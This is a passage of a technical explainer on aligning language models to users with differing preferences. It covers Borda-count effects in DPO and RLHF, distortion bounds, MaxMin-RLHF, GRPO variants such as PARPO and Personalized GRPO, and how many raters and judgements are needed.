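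If all users have the same rewards, the Borda ranking matches the order of those rewards, so using it does no harm. If users differ, the ranking can depend on which responses the developer included. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean reward, and DPO favours it when the third response makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the data. DPO switches to the first response when that share is 4 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not help, because the problem exists even with infinitely many judgements.

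The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Users in the first two groups give their favourite length a reward of 4, all users give medium summaries a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The mean reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time, so DPO ranks them highest.

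To see how common such sensitivity is, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 US surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how much each political group favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in a set of comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20 per cent), and the top answer for 136 (9 per cent). The survey respondents were answering questions about themselves, such as how likely they were to buy an electric car, rather than judging a chatbot's responses. The percentages therefore show that the problem can arise with real differences of opinion, but not how often it affects language models.

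Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the targeting loss. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from customers who are mostly well off. Most of them would rather see something other than information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training removes the information, which slightly helps the majority and greatly harms the students who needed it. The example has the same structure as the 60 and 40 per cent split above.

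### What anonymous judgements cannot reveal

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem with the same data. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the ranking of responses by mean reward from anonymous judgements if there are at least two types of user. Single judgements cannot distinguish the 60 and 40 per cent split from a population in which every user has a reward difference of +0.14, because the first response wins 54 per cent of choices in both. The best single policy favours the first response in one population and the second in the other, so no method can get both right from these judgements.

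The same paper shows that estimating Var_u(d_u) from anonymous data is also impossible for any method that minimises an average loss over the data, as most methods in practical use do. Linking two judgements by the same user makes an estimate possible, because the covariance between two judgements of the same comparison is Var_u(p_u). Dividing this covariance by the squared slope of the sigmoid at d̄ gives approximately Var_u(d_u). Shirali and colleagues estimate the covariance with a model trained on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, so nobody has to judge the same comparison twice, but the estimate relies on the model generalising. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the response in the middle, while the version with the variance correction favoured those on either side, as the best single policy does.

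If a developer can get one judgement from every type of user on each comparison, the unanimous votes are enough to recover the mean reward difference exactly. For a single user with reward difference d, the odds of choosing the first response are sigmoid(d)/sigmoid(−d) = e^d. Multiplying these odds over all types gives the odds that a unanimous vote favours the first response, e^(Σd_u). Dividing the log of those odds by the number of types gives the mean difference. However, this method discards every comparison on which anyone disagrees. Suppose there are five equally common types, three with a reward difference of +2 and two with −4. Unanimous votes favour the second response by e² to 1, which correctly gives a mean of −0.4, but only 0.19 per cent of votes are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds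 the best single policy must also discard non-unanimous votes.

They tested this method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The rankings implied by ordinary DPO agreed with the mean reward on 67.4 per cent of test comparisons, and those from the unanimous-vote method agreed on 71.7 per cent. For reward models, agreement rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. These results favour the new method somewhat, because the researchers kept drawing simulated votes on each pair of texts until all three types agreed, so each label used many more judgements than a label for ordinary DPO. They suggest that it would be more practical to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data for a single policy.

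Another remedy is to collect rankings of three or more responses, as in the proof by Qin and colleagues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues also recommend richer feedback than binary choices.

Even with enough data on each user, the mean reward is a debatable target. Users' choices alone don't show whether they have strong preferences or judge carefully, so the 40 per cent in the example may care twice as much as the majority, or they may only pay more attention. If everybody cares equally, the first response, which DPO favours, is the right one.

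### How large the targeting loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers x to y with probability sigmoid(k(u(x) − u(y))). Choices are less noisy when k is larger. The distortion of a training method is the average utility of the best single policy divided by that of the policy the method finds, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, half the utility that the best single policy would give them.

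With one judgement per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), again because the sigmoid is curved. If k = 5, a user with a utility gap of 1 between two responses has a choice probability 0.49 away from an even chance. A hundred users with gaps of 0.01 in the other direction have the same total utility gap, but their choice probabilities are each 0.0125 away from an even chance, or 1.25 in total. Their weak preferences therefore outweigh the strong one by a factor of 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, which is the lower bound for k = 5.

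RLHF without a penalty picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most of order k². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the upper bound to k(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), exactly twice the lower bound for any method.

| k | How often a user with the largest possible utility gap picks the preferred response | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
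|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Within-user variance helps here, because how consistently a user chooses shows how strong each preference is. A user may choose at random between two similar responses but reliably between two very different ones. Brodkey and colleagues point out that perfectly consistent choices show only the order of a user's preferences. Noisier users therefore make the worst case less severe, although a developer needs more judgements to average out the noise.

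The worst case becomes much worse when a penalty or limit keeps the policy near a reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which the distortion of RLHF and DPO then grows exponentially with k. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve a popular response, c, so the reward model fits those well but ranks two other responses, a and b, in the wrong order. The reference model hardly ever gives c, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training therefore mainly shifts the policy between a and b, and it favors the worse one. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons between responses that the model is likely to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses have the same distribution as the reference model's responses.

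Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that uses no reward model. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without the limit. The impossibility result still applies to it. In the 60 and 40 per cent example, it favours the first response because that response wins 54 per cent of the time.

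All these figures come from populations designed to cause trouble, so they are a poor guide to the loss in a typical one. Brodkey and colleagues measured the loss on real tastes, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used the remaining ratings to measure utility. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28, so that group got 78 per cent of the utility of its own best fixed policy. Their method, which adapts the policy to the groups each user belongs to, reduced the distortion to 1.08, or 93 per cent of that utility. They prove that the distortion approaches 1 when the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy can give. When group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the general limit.

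### Losses that fall on a minority

The average loss does not show who bears it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early lower limit on what one group loses when a single reward model serves everybody. Their "alignment gap" is the loss β KL(π || π_u) for the group, and they prove that

gap ≥ λε(1 − η)/(64β²LD²).

η is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups. D bounds the size of the features in the reward model, and λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the policy. The limit rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual, but it is a poor guide to the size of the loss. When rewards differed by +1 and −1, the loss never exceeded 0.5, so the factor 1/β² can hold at small β only if L also grows.

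Chakraborty and colleagues also used GPT-4 to simulate judgements by two groups with different tastes. They trained single reward models on these judgements and varied the ratio between the groups. The last column weights the two accuracies by that ratio.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
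| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss would. Average accuracy is still no lower than at 1 to 1, because the smaller minority pulls the average down less. A developer who tracks only average accuracy would not notice the problem.

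MaxMin-RLHF still trains a single policy, but it maximises the reward of the worst-off group instead of the average reward. It first sorts users into groups by alternately assigning each user to the reward model that best fits their judgements and retraining each model on its assigned users. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and trains the policy to raise that reward. In one test, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original 57.5 per cent of the time by the majority's criteria and 60.0 per cent by the minority's. With a single reward model trained on a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority data, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so the gap for the majority means little, but the gap for the minority is larger and also appeared in the other two datasets.

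This objective makes the policy depend on leniency again. Suppose one group assigns rewards of 2 and 0 to two responses, and another assigns 0 and 4. Ignoring the penalty, the worst-off group does best when the policy gives the first response two-thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average reward of 1.33. If the first group scores everything 3 points higher, its preferences are the same, but the policy that maximises the lowest reward gives the first response only one-sixth of the time. A developer can infer only differences between rewards from users' judgements, so cannot tell which of these policies is right. Shirali and colleagues rule out the max-min objective for a similar reason. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses in the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. A developer who wants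 to protect the worst-off group could instead minimise the largest shortfall between what a group gets and what its own best policy would give it, because adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves that shortfall unchanged.

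## Pooled reward averages in reinforcement learning

Leniency doesn't affect which response a user prefers, but it can affect training if an algorithm compares one user's scores with another's. This can happen in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older algorithms train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses instead:

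1. Sample several responses to the same prompt from the current model.
2. Score each one. Suppose four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6.
3. Subtract the group's mean, 4, which leaves −2, 0, 0 and 2.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, 1.41. The results, −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, are the responses' advantages.
5. Make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets that response's advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference model.

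Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the model learns. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With eight answers marked right or wrong, a question with one right answer has 44 per cent of the weight of an evenly split question without the division and 66 per cent with it.

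### A generous and a strict scorer in one group

Suppose a group mixes responses written for two users. As in the earlier example of leniency, the generous user scores a good response 9 and a poor one 7, and the strict user scores a good one 5 and a poor one 3. The pooled mean is 6 and the pooled standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.

| User and response | Score | Advantage from pooled figures | Advantage from the user's own figures |
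|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, good | 9 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Generous, poor | 7 | +0.45 | −1 |
| Strict, good | 5 | −0.45 | +1 |
| Strict, poor | 3 | −1.34 | −1 |

With pooled figures, training reinforces the generous user's poor response and discourages the strict user's good one.

These errors can still cancel over many samples. Suppose the model is given the user's identity and produces each of two responses half the time, so making one less likely makes the other more likely. Ignoring the division for now, when the model samples the generous user's good response, the advantage of 3 pushes it towards that response. When it samples the poor response, the advantage of 1 pushes it towards the poor one. The average push towards the good response is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. For the strict user it is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. Subtracting each user's own mean would give the same average, but every push would be 1 instead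 of 3 or −1. The difference in leniency therefore adds noise with a variance of 4 but leaves the average direction correct.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Stratified GRPO* for responses sorted into categories. The variance of advantages around a pooled mean exceeds the variance around category means by exactly the variance between the categories, which in the example is 5 − 1 = 4. They sort responses by how many web searches the model makes before answering, which the model can change. If responses with two searches tend to get higher rewards than responses with none, that difference is useful information, and subtracting category means removes it. A model can't choose its user, so subtracting each user's own mean removes no such information.

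Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes matters worse in small groups. Suppose each group has one response for a generous user and one for a strict user, and the generous user's score is always higher. After division, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the quality of the responses. Training reinforces the generous user's good and poor responses equally and discourages the strict user's equally, so on average the model learns nothing. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two amounts to learning from pairwise comparisons. Here each comparison is between two users' scoring habits. In a large mixed group, by contrast, the standard deviation hardly changes from sample to sample, so dividing by it shrinks every advantage by about the same factor.

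All of this depends on mixing users in a group, which GRPO does not normally do. Developers usually put information about the user in a personalised model's prompt, so all responses to one prompt belong to one user. In *More Than a Score* (2026), for example, a recommender system samples each group from a single user's history. Subtracting the group's mean then removes leniency, and dividing by its standard deviation removes any difference in how widely users spread their scores. The generous and strict users above would both produce advantages of +1 and −1.

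### PARPO and its measure of heterogeneity

Zhang and colleagues argue that standard GRPO is biased when users differ, and propose a replacement called PARPO (Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization). Their analysis starts from the heterogeneity measure described earlier, the variance across users of their mean personalised reward. For a query q it is

H(q) = E_u[(μ_u(q) − μ_pool(q))²],

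where μ_u(q) is user u's mean and μ_pool(q) is the mean over all users.

They then limit how far a pooled advantage can be from one that uses the user's own figures. Let R be the reward, V_u and σ_u the user's mean and standard deviation, and V_pool and σ_pool the pooled ones. Since R − V_pool = (R − V_u) + (V_u − V_pool), the error is

(R − V_pool)/σ_pool − (R − V_u)/σ_u = (V_u − V_pool)/σ_pool + (R − V_u)(1/σ_pool − 1/σ_u).

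The last bracket equals (σ_u − σ_pool)/(σ_u σ_pool). If no standard deviation is below σ_min, taking absolute values gives

error ≤ |V_u − V_pool|/σ_min + |R − V_u| × |σ_u − σ_pool|/σ_min².

Zhang and colleagues also add a small constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The term with V_u − V_pool comes from using the wrong mean, and the other term comes from using the wrong scale. For the generous user's poor response, the actual error is 0.45 − (−1) = 1.45. With σ_min = 1, the limit is 2 + 1.24 = 3.24, more than twice the actual error.

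If users differ little in the general quality of the responses they receive, H(q) limits the error from using the wrong mean, because users' means are on average at most √H(q) from the pooled mean. But in the earlier examples of raw scores, H(q) is 4 for the generous and strict users, who prefer the same response, and zero when one user scores the two responses 8 and 4 and the other scores them 4 and 8. In the second case, the pooled mean and standard deviation match each user's own, so pooling causes no error even though the users want opposite things. A high H(q) is therefore a reason to keep users' scores separate during training, but it is weak evidence about the personalisation gain in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

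### How PARPO calculates an advantage

PARPO scores each response separately for general quality and for the user's personal preference. The general-quality track is ordinary GRPO. The personal track keeps a running mean m_u and variance v_u of each user's personal rewards, updating them with each new batch. Its baseline is

b = max(group mean, m_u − γ√v_u),

where γ sets a safety margin. The personal advantage is (R − b)/√v_u, and the model trains on a weighted sum of the two tracks' advantages.

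Taking the larger of two numbers stops this baseline from falling too low, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe it as one that cannot drift too far above the user's historical average. Suppose a user's running mean is 8, the standard deviation is 1 and γ is 1, so the baseline is at least 7. If four responses to a hard prompt score 4, 5, 6 and 7, their personal advantages are −3, −2, −1 and 0, so this track does not reinforce even the best response. When the group's mean is above the minimum, the baseline is the same as in GRPO, and only the divisor differs.

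Changing the divisor could matter a good deal. Suppose four responses score 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 1.73, although the difference may be only noise in the reward. If the user's scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.5, PARPO gives it 0.15. Near-ties account for much of the within-user variance in judgements, so it makes sense not to train on them as if they were strong preferences. This benefit would exist even with only one user.

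Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a baseline made only from the user's history, the error is at most (δ_u + ε_u)/σ_u, where δ_u is the upper limit on the distance between the historical average and the user's true mean for this query, and ε_u is the margin. But a historical average covers many queries. If a user's mean is 8 on easy prompts and 4 on hard ones, the average over equal numbers of both is 6, so δ_u is 2 for every prompt, which is as large as the error from pooling the generous and strict users.

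Zhang and colleagues also analyse an extension that averages over similar users. Let ρ be their ratio from earlier, the share of H(q) that remains inside groups. They conclude that PARPO has the smaller error if

average anchor error + average margin ≤ (1 − √ρ)√H(q).

If ρ = 0.29, as it is for the specialists and beginners in the earlier example of nested groups, the left side must be at most 46 per cent of √H(q).

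This condition makes PARPO's upper limit on error lower than GRPO's, but it doesn't show that PARPO's actual error is lower. GRPO's limit is also especially loose here, because it stays near √H(q)/σ_min even when every group comes from one user and the true error from leniency is zero. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the group mean averages several responses for the same user, so each group in their method also contains only one user. A running average does have the advantage of being steadier. With four responses, the standard error of a group's mean is half the standard deviation of the user's rewards. A long history reduces that sampling error but ignores differences between prompts.

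### Results for PARPO

Zhang and colleagues tested PARPO on three sets of tasks:

- ETAPP has 16 invented users with profiles and asks an assistant to help them with tasks such as scheduling and shopping. A language model scores each attempt from 0 to 5 for procedure, personalisation and proactivity, and the overall score is the total divided by 15.
- ETAPP-Hard has 200 harder instructions, each repeated for all 16 users. The researchers shuffled the 3,200 resulting tasks before setting aside 320 for testing, so nearly every test instruction also appears in training with other users.
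- SJAgent asks for business advice for merchants on 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform. A language model gives five scores from 0 to 4, and the overall score is the total divided by 20.

They compared the full system with eight other methods, including plain prompting, memory systems and several GRPO variants. SkillRL, which stores successful behaviour as reusable skills, was the strongest overall.

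| Task and size of model | GRPO | SkillRL | Full PARPO system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP, 4 billion parameters | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| ETAPP, 8 billion | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| ETAPP-Hard, 4 billion | 0.631 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
| ETAPP-Hard, 8 billion | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.798 |
| SJAgent, 4 billion | 0.659 | 0.763 | 0.811 |
| SJAgent, 8 billion | 0.725 | 0.793 | 0.827 |

The full system came first every time, and 15 human experts also preferred its answers on 20 ETAPP tasks. On SJAgent, however, little of the improvement was in personalisation. With the smaller model, the system scored 2.896 for matching the merchant's profile, against 2.894 for the best competing trained method. The gains were larger on other measures, such as grounding claims in evidence.

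The full system also includes a memory of past skills and a neural model of each user's preferences. To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time, using the smaller model on ETAPP:

| Change to the system | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.771 |
| No skill memory | 0.701 |
| GRPO in place of PARPO | 0.723 |
| Separate tracks, but no user history | 0.725 |
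| No personal reward | 0.721 |
| No neural preference model | 0.760 |
| Neural preference model without its "interest" half | 0.719 |

Separating the tracks, an idea from *GDPO* (2026), hardly helped by itself. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them up because GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Most of PARPO's gain over GRPO came from adding the user history, which raised the score from 0.725 to 0.771. This is the best evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that the history works by removing leniency. ETAPP-Hard's prompts contain the user's profile, and if ETAPP's do too, grouping by prompt already separates users. The result could be explained equally well by the history providing a steadier divisor.

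In the last two rows of the table, removing half of the neural preference model lowered the score by 5 points, but removing all of it lowered the score by only 1. Either half a model is worse than none, or scores vary by several points between training runs. If they vary that much, the 4.6-point gain from the user history could be partly luck.

### Personalized GRPO

Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) proposed a simpler change in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They assign each user to a preference group and keep a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all rewards for that group. The advantage of a response is (R − μ_p)/σ_p. They call the method P-GRPO, a label that Zhang and colleagues' appendix also uses for PARPO's estimator. Personalized GRPO has one reward track and a history for each preference group, while PARPO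 has two tracks and a history for each user.

If μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the responses sampled for one prompt, then R − μ_p = (R − μ_G) + (μ_G − μ_p), and dividing by σ_p gives

new advantage = (σ_G/σ_p) × GRPO advantage + (μ_G − μ_p)/σ_p.

The added term, which Wang and colleagues call a bias correction, raises or lowers the advantages of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it has little effect on the average direction of training. It can even recreate the problem of mixed users in another form. Suppose a preference group's mean is 6, an easy prompt yields scores of 9 and 7, and a hard one yields 5 and 3. Training then reinforces the worse response to the easy prompt (7) and discourages the better response to the hard one (5).

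The Personalized GRPO paper argues that GRPO favours some preference groups over others. In its example, responses pass 90, 10 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and the average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively. But Personalized GRPO gives the same figures. At a 90 per cent pass rate, the group's mean reward μ_p is 0.9 and its standard deviation σ_p is 0.3, so a pass has an advantage of 0.33 and a failure −3, and the average size is 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. In the paper's algorithm, each set of responses also comes from one preference and one prompt, so GRPO would not be mixing preferences.

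The experiments are more persuasive than this argument. The main one uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to pick which of four films a user watched next, given the user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history. They sorted users into ten groups by demographic details and compared their method with Stratified GRPO and with variational preference learning, which infers hidden preference types.

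| Method | Accuracy | p-value against GRPO | Accuracy gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | – | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 0.085 | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 0.054 | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 0.009 | 11.3 points |

To test whether the groups mattered, they replaced half, then all, of the users' group labels with random ones. Accuracy fell from 75.7 per cent to 74.3 and then 72.0. With a single group for everybody, it was 73.0. Completely random groups all have about the same average reward, so they should perform about as well as a single group, and the 1-point difference gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The p-values don't cover this variation, since they come from comparing answers on the test questions. Still, using ten real groups instead of one added 2.7 points,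 so meaningful groups probably help, possibly because a group's average is closer than a global one to the reward a user's responses normally get, which makes the updates less noisy.

The results for generated text were mixed. For music reviews by seven invented characters, the similarity between Qwen3-8B's reviews and the reference texts rose from 0.581 with GRPO to 0.615 with Personalized GRPO. On two datasets of real users, it barely changed (0.527 to 0.530 for book reviews, and 0.2905 to 0.2907 for song descriptions). Language models acting as judges preferred Personalized GRPO's book reviews 67 to 75 per cent of the time, and its song descriptions 50 to 56 per cent. The book data had no user profiles, so star ratings served as the preference groups. The book experiment therefore tests whether the model can write a convincing review for a given star rating, not whether it can adapt to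 a person.

The number of groups also affected the results. On MovieLens, accuracy was between 75.2 and 76.1 per cent with 5 to 25 groups, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was smallest, at 6.9 points, with 20 groups. With 50 groups, accuracy fell to 74.1 per cent and the gap widened to 26.9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to having too little data in each group.

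## How many users and how many judgements per user are needed

To serve each user's own tastes, a model has to learn them from judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. When it has seen only a few judgements from a user, it may do better to treat that user as average. The between-user share of variance determines how many judgements the model needs before a user's own history predicts their preferences better than the average does.

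### The break-even number

Suppose a developer wants to estimate one stable quantity for each user, such as how much more the user likes one response than another. Let τ² be its between-user variance, σ² the within-user variance of a single measurement, and s = τ²/(τ² + σ²) the between-user share. One option is to average the user's own n measurements, which gives an expected squared error of σ²/n. Another is to use the population average for everybody. If the developer knows that average precisely, the expected squared error is the between-user variance, τ². The two errors are equal when σ²/n = τ², so the break-even number is

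n₀ = σ²/τ² = (1 − s)/s.

At a share of 10 per cent, n₀ is 9, so with eight measurements or fewer, the user's own average is a worse estimate than everybody else's average. At a share of 4 per cent, n₀ is 24. For the Vienna ratings of faces and paintings, with shares of 37 and 46 per cent, n₀ is below 2.

A weighted compromise is better than either. Give the user's own average a weight λ and the population average a weight 1 − λ. Noise in the user's measurements is independent of the user's taste, so the errors add:

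error = λ²σ²/n + (1 − λ)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λσ²/n = (1 − λ)τ², and therefore

λ = n/(n + n₀), error = τ² × n₀/(n + n₀).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each user's estimate towards the average. At n = n₀ the weights are equal and the error is τ²/2, half the error of either simple estimate. The table shows the errors for a share of 10 per cent, as multiples of τ².

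| Judgements from the user | Weight on the user's own average | Error of own average | Error of population average | Error of weighted compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 75% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 81 | 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 |

Returns diminish quickly. Halving the error takes n₀ judgements, but cutting it by 90 per cent takes nine times as many.

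The developer does not need to know n₀ exactly, so a rough estimate of the between-user share is enough to set the weight. If the true value of n₀ is 9 and the developer assumes 3, the weight after nine judgements is 75 per cent instead of 50. The error is then (0.5625 + 0.0625)τ² = 0.625τ², only a quarter above the minimum. Assuming 27 gives the same error.

A user's history can also improve the choice of response long before it improves the estimate. In the earlier population split between choice probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, n₀ is 24, and the population average gives the developer no reason to pick either response. Giving each user the response they chose in one earlier judgement succeeds 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Using the majority of nine earlier judgements raises this to 54.7 per cent, and knowing each user's probability exactly would raise it to 60 per cent.

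Predicting that a user will repeat their last choice on the same comparison is correct at a rate equal to the repeat agreement. For the Vienna paintings, this rate is an estimated 76 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for always picking the generally better painting. But people seldom ask a chatbot the same question twice, so a model has to infer a user's preferences on new prompts from their choices on old ones, which takes more data.

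Suppose rewards depend on K features, and the options in each comparison differ on a random mixture of them. The user's n judgements are then used to estimate K weights instead of one, so the error of an estimate from those judgements alone is about Kσ²/n. This raises the break-even number to about K(1 − s)/s, which is 54 with six features and a share of 10 per cent. Shrinkage still helps below that number, but a developer who tries to learn many separate tastes from a few judgements will mostly serve the average user.

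### Many users or many judgements from each

The population average has to come from data too. If m users give n judgements each, the variance of the overall average is (τ² + σ²/n)/m. For a fixed budget of N = mn judgements this equals

τ²/m + σ²/N.

The within-user part depends only on the total number of judgements, while the between-user part falls only when more people take part. For a fixed number of judgements, it is therefore best to collect one from each person.

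Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. Let L be a model's true average loss over all users and L_S its average loss on data from m raters with n judgements each. For a given model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L_S| ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + V))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the loss within a user, averaged over users, and V is the variance across users of each user's average loss. The loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof treats each user's average loss as a single observation, splits its variance with the law of total variance, and applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can be from its expected value.

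More judgements per rater shrink only W/n, so with a fixed set of raters the limit never reaches zero, however many judgements each rater makes. More raters shrink the whole expression towards zero, at a rate of about 1/√m. The table compares three ways of allocating 1,000 judgements. The middle column assumes a total variance of 1 and a share of 10 per cent. The last column uses W = 0.09, V = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

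| Design | Variance of the population average | Barreto and colleagues' limit on the error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, 1 judgement each | 0.0010 | 0.028 |
| 100 raters, 10 judgements each | 0.0019 | 0.052 |
| 20 raters, 50 judgements each | 0.0059 | 0.152 |

A hundred raters who each gave unlimited judgements would still leave a limit of 0.042, higher than for 1,000 judgements from 1,000 people.

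W and V describe the loss, not the reward or the choice probability. Suppose users fall into two opposed camps and a shared model predicts 50 per cent for every comparison. The loss is always log 2 (before rescaling), so W and V are both zero even though users disagree as much as possible. Conversely, if all users are identical and perfectly consistent, W is still positive whenever the model predicts some comparisons better than others. The inequality limits how far the measured loss can be from the true loss, but it does not show how low the loss is or how much users would gain from personalisation.

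A second result from the same paper limits how much worse the model that training selects can be than the best model available. This limit also grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models that training can choose from. A model that can tell users apart belongs to a larger set, so training it generally takes more data. Telling users apart has no benefit when they all agree, but it can lower the loss when they disagree, as in the two-response game, and this may outweigh the need for more data.

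In practice each new person also costs something to recruit and train. If that cost equals c judgements, a budget of C judgements pays for m = C/(c + n) users, and the variance of the population average is (τ² + σ²/n)(c + n)/C. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives τ² = cσ²/n², so

n = √(c × n₀).

If recruiting a person costs as much as 16 judgements and n₀ is 9, the best number of judgements per person is 12.

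Although one judgement per person suits learning about the population, it also makes the between-user share of variance impossible to measure, so the developer can't tell whether personalisation is worth trying. When that share is small, asking each person for a second judgement makes the population average only slightly less precise. For a fixed total number of judgements, asking each person n times instead of once multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)s, where s is the between-user share. At a share of 10 per cent, asking 500 people twice gives a variance only 10 per cent higher than asking 1,000 people once. The developer can also ask for repeats from a subset of people and collect single judgements from the rest.

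Personalised reward models need more than two judgements from each rater, because they have to link one person's tastes across many comparisons. Barreto and colleagues did not follow their own advice in their main experiments. Their default set-up had 60 simulated raters, and the training schedule implies about 3,200 judgements each. When they raised the number of raters from 20 to 100, they lengthened training to keep the judgements per rater constant. Accuracy improved, as the theory predicts, but the total number of judgements also rose fivefold, so the experiment does not test whether spreading a fixed number of judgements across more raters improves accuracy.

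### How quickly a model adapts to a new user

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model first learns the features and every rater's weights together. To adapt to a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights. This second stage is ordinary logistic regression, so every local optimum is also a global one, and it needs little data when there are few weights.

They built the model from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, by replacing its final layer with one output per feature. The prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training examples in the version they used. The users were the simulated ones described earlier, with likes and dislikes for 13 properties such as a response's length or its proportion of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and had to learn them. The researchers then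 adapted it to 500 new users and measured how often it correctly predicted their choices on new comparisons.

| Judgements from each new user | Accuracy with 32 learned features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A shared reward model with no adaptation scored 62.6 per cent, so the personalised model did worse than the shared one with five judgements or fewer. The break-even formula predicts this pattern for an estimate without shrinkage, and the adaptation stage fits only the new user's judgements, with no term that pulls the weights towards the average user. With 30 judgements, the personalised model's advantage was 14 points, although the 99 per cent margin of error on that result was about 8 points either way.

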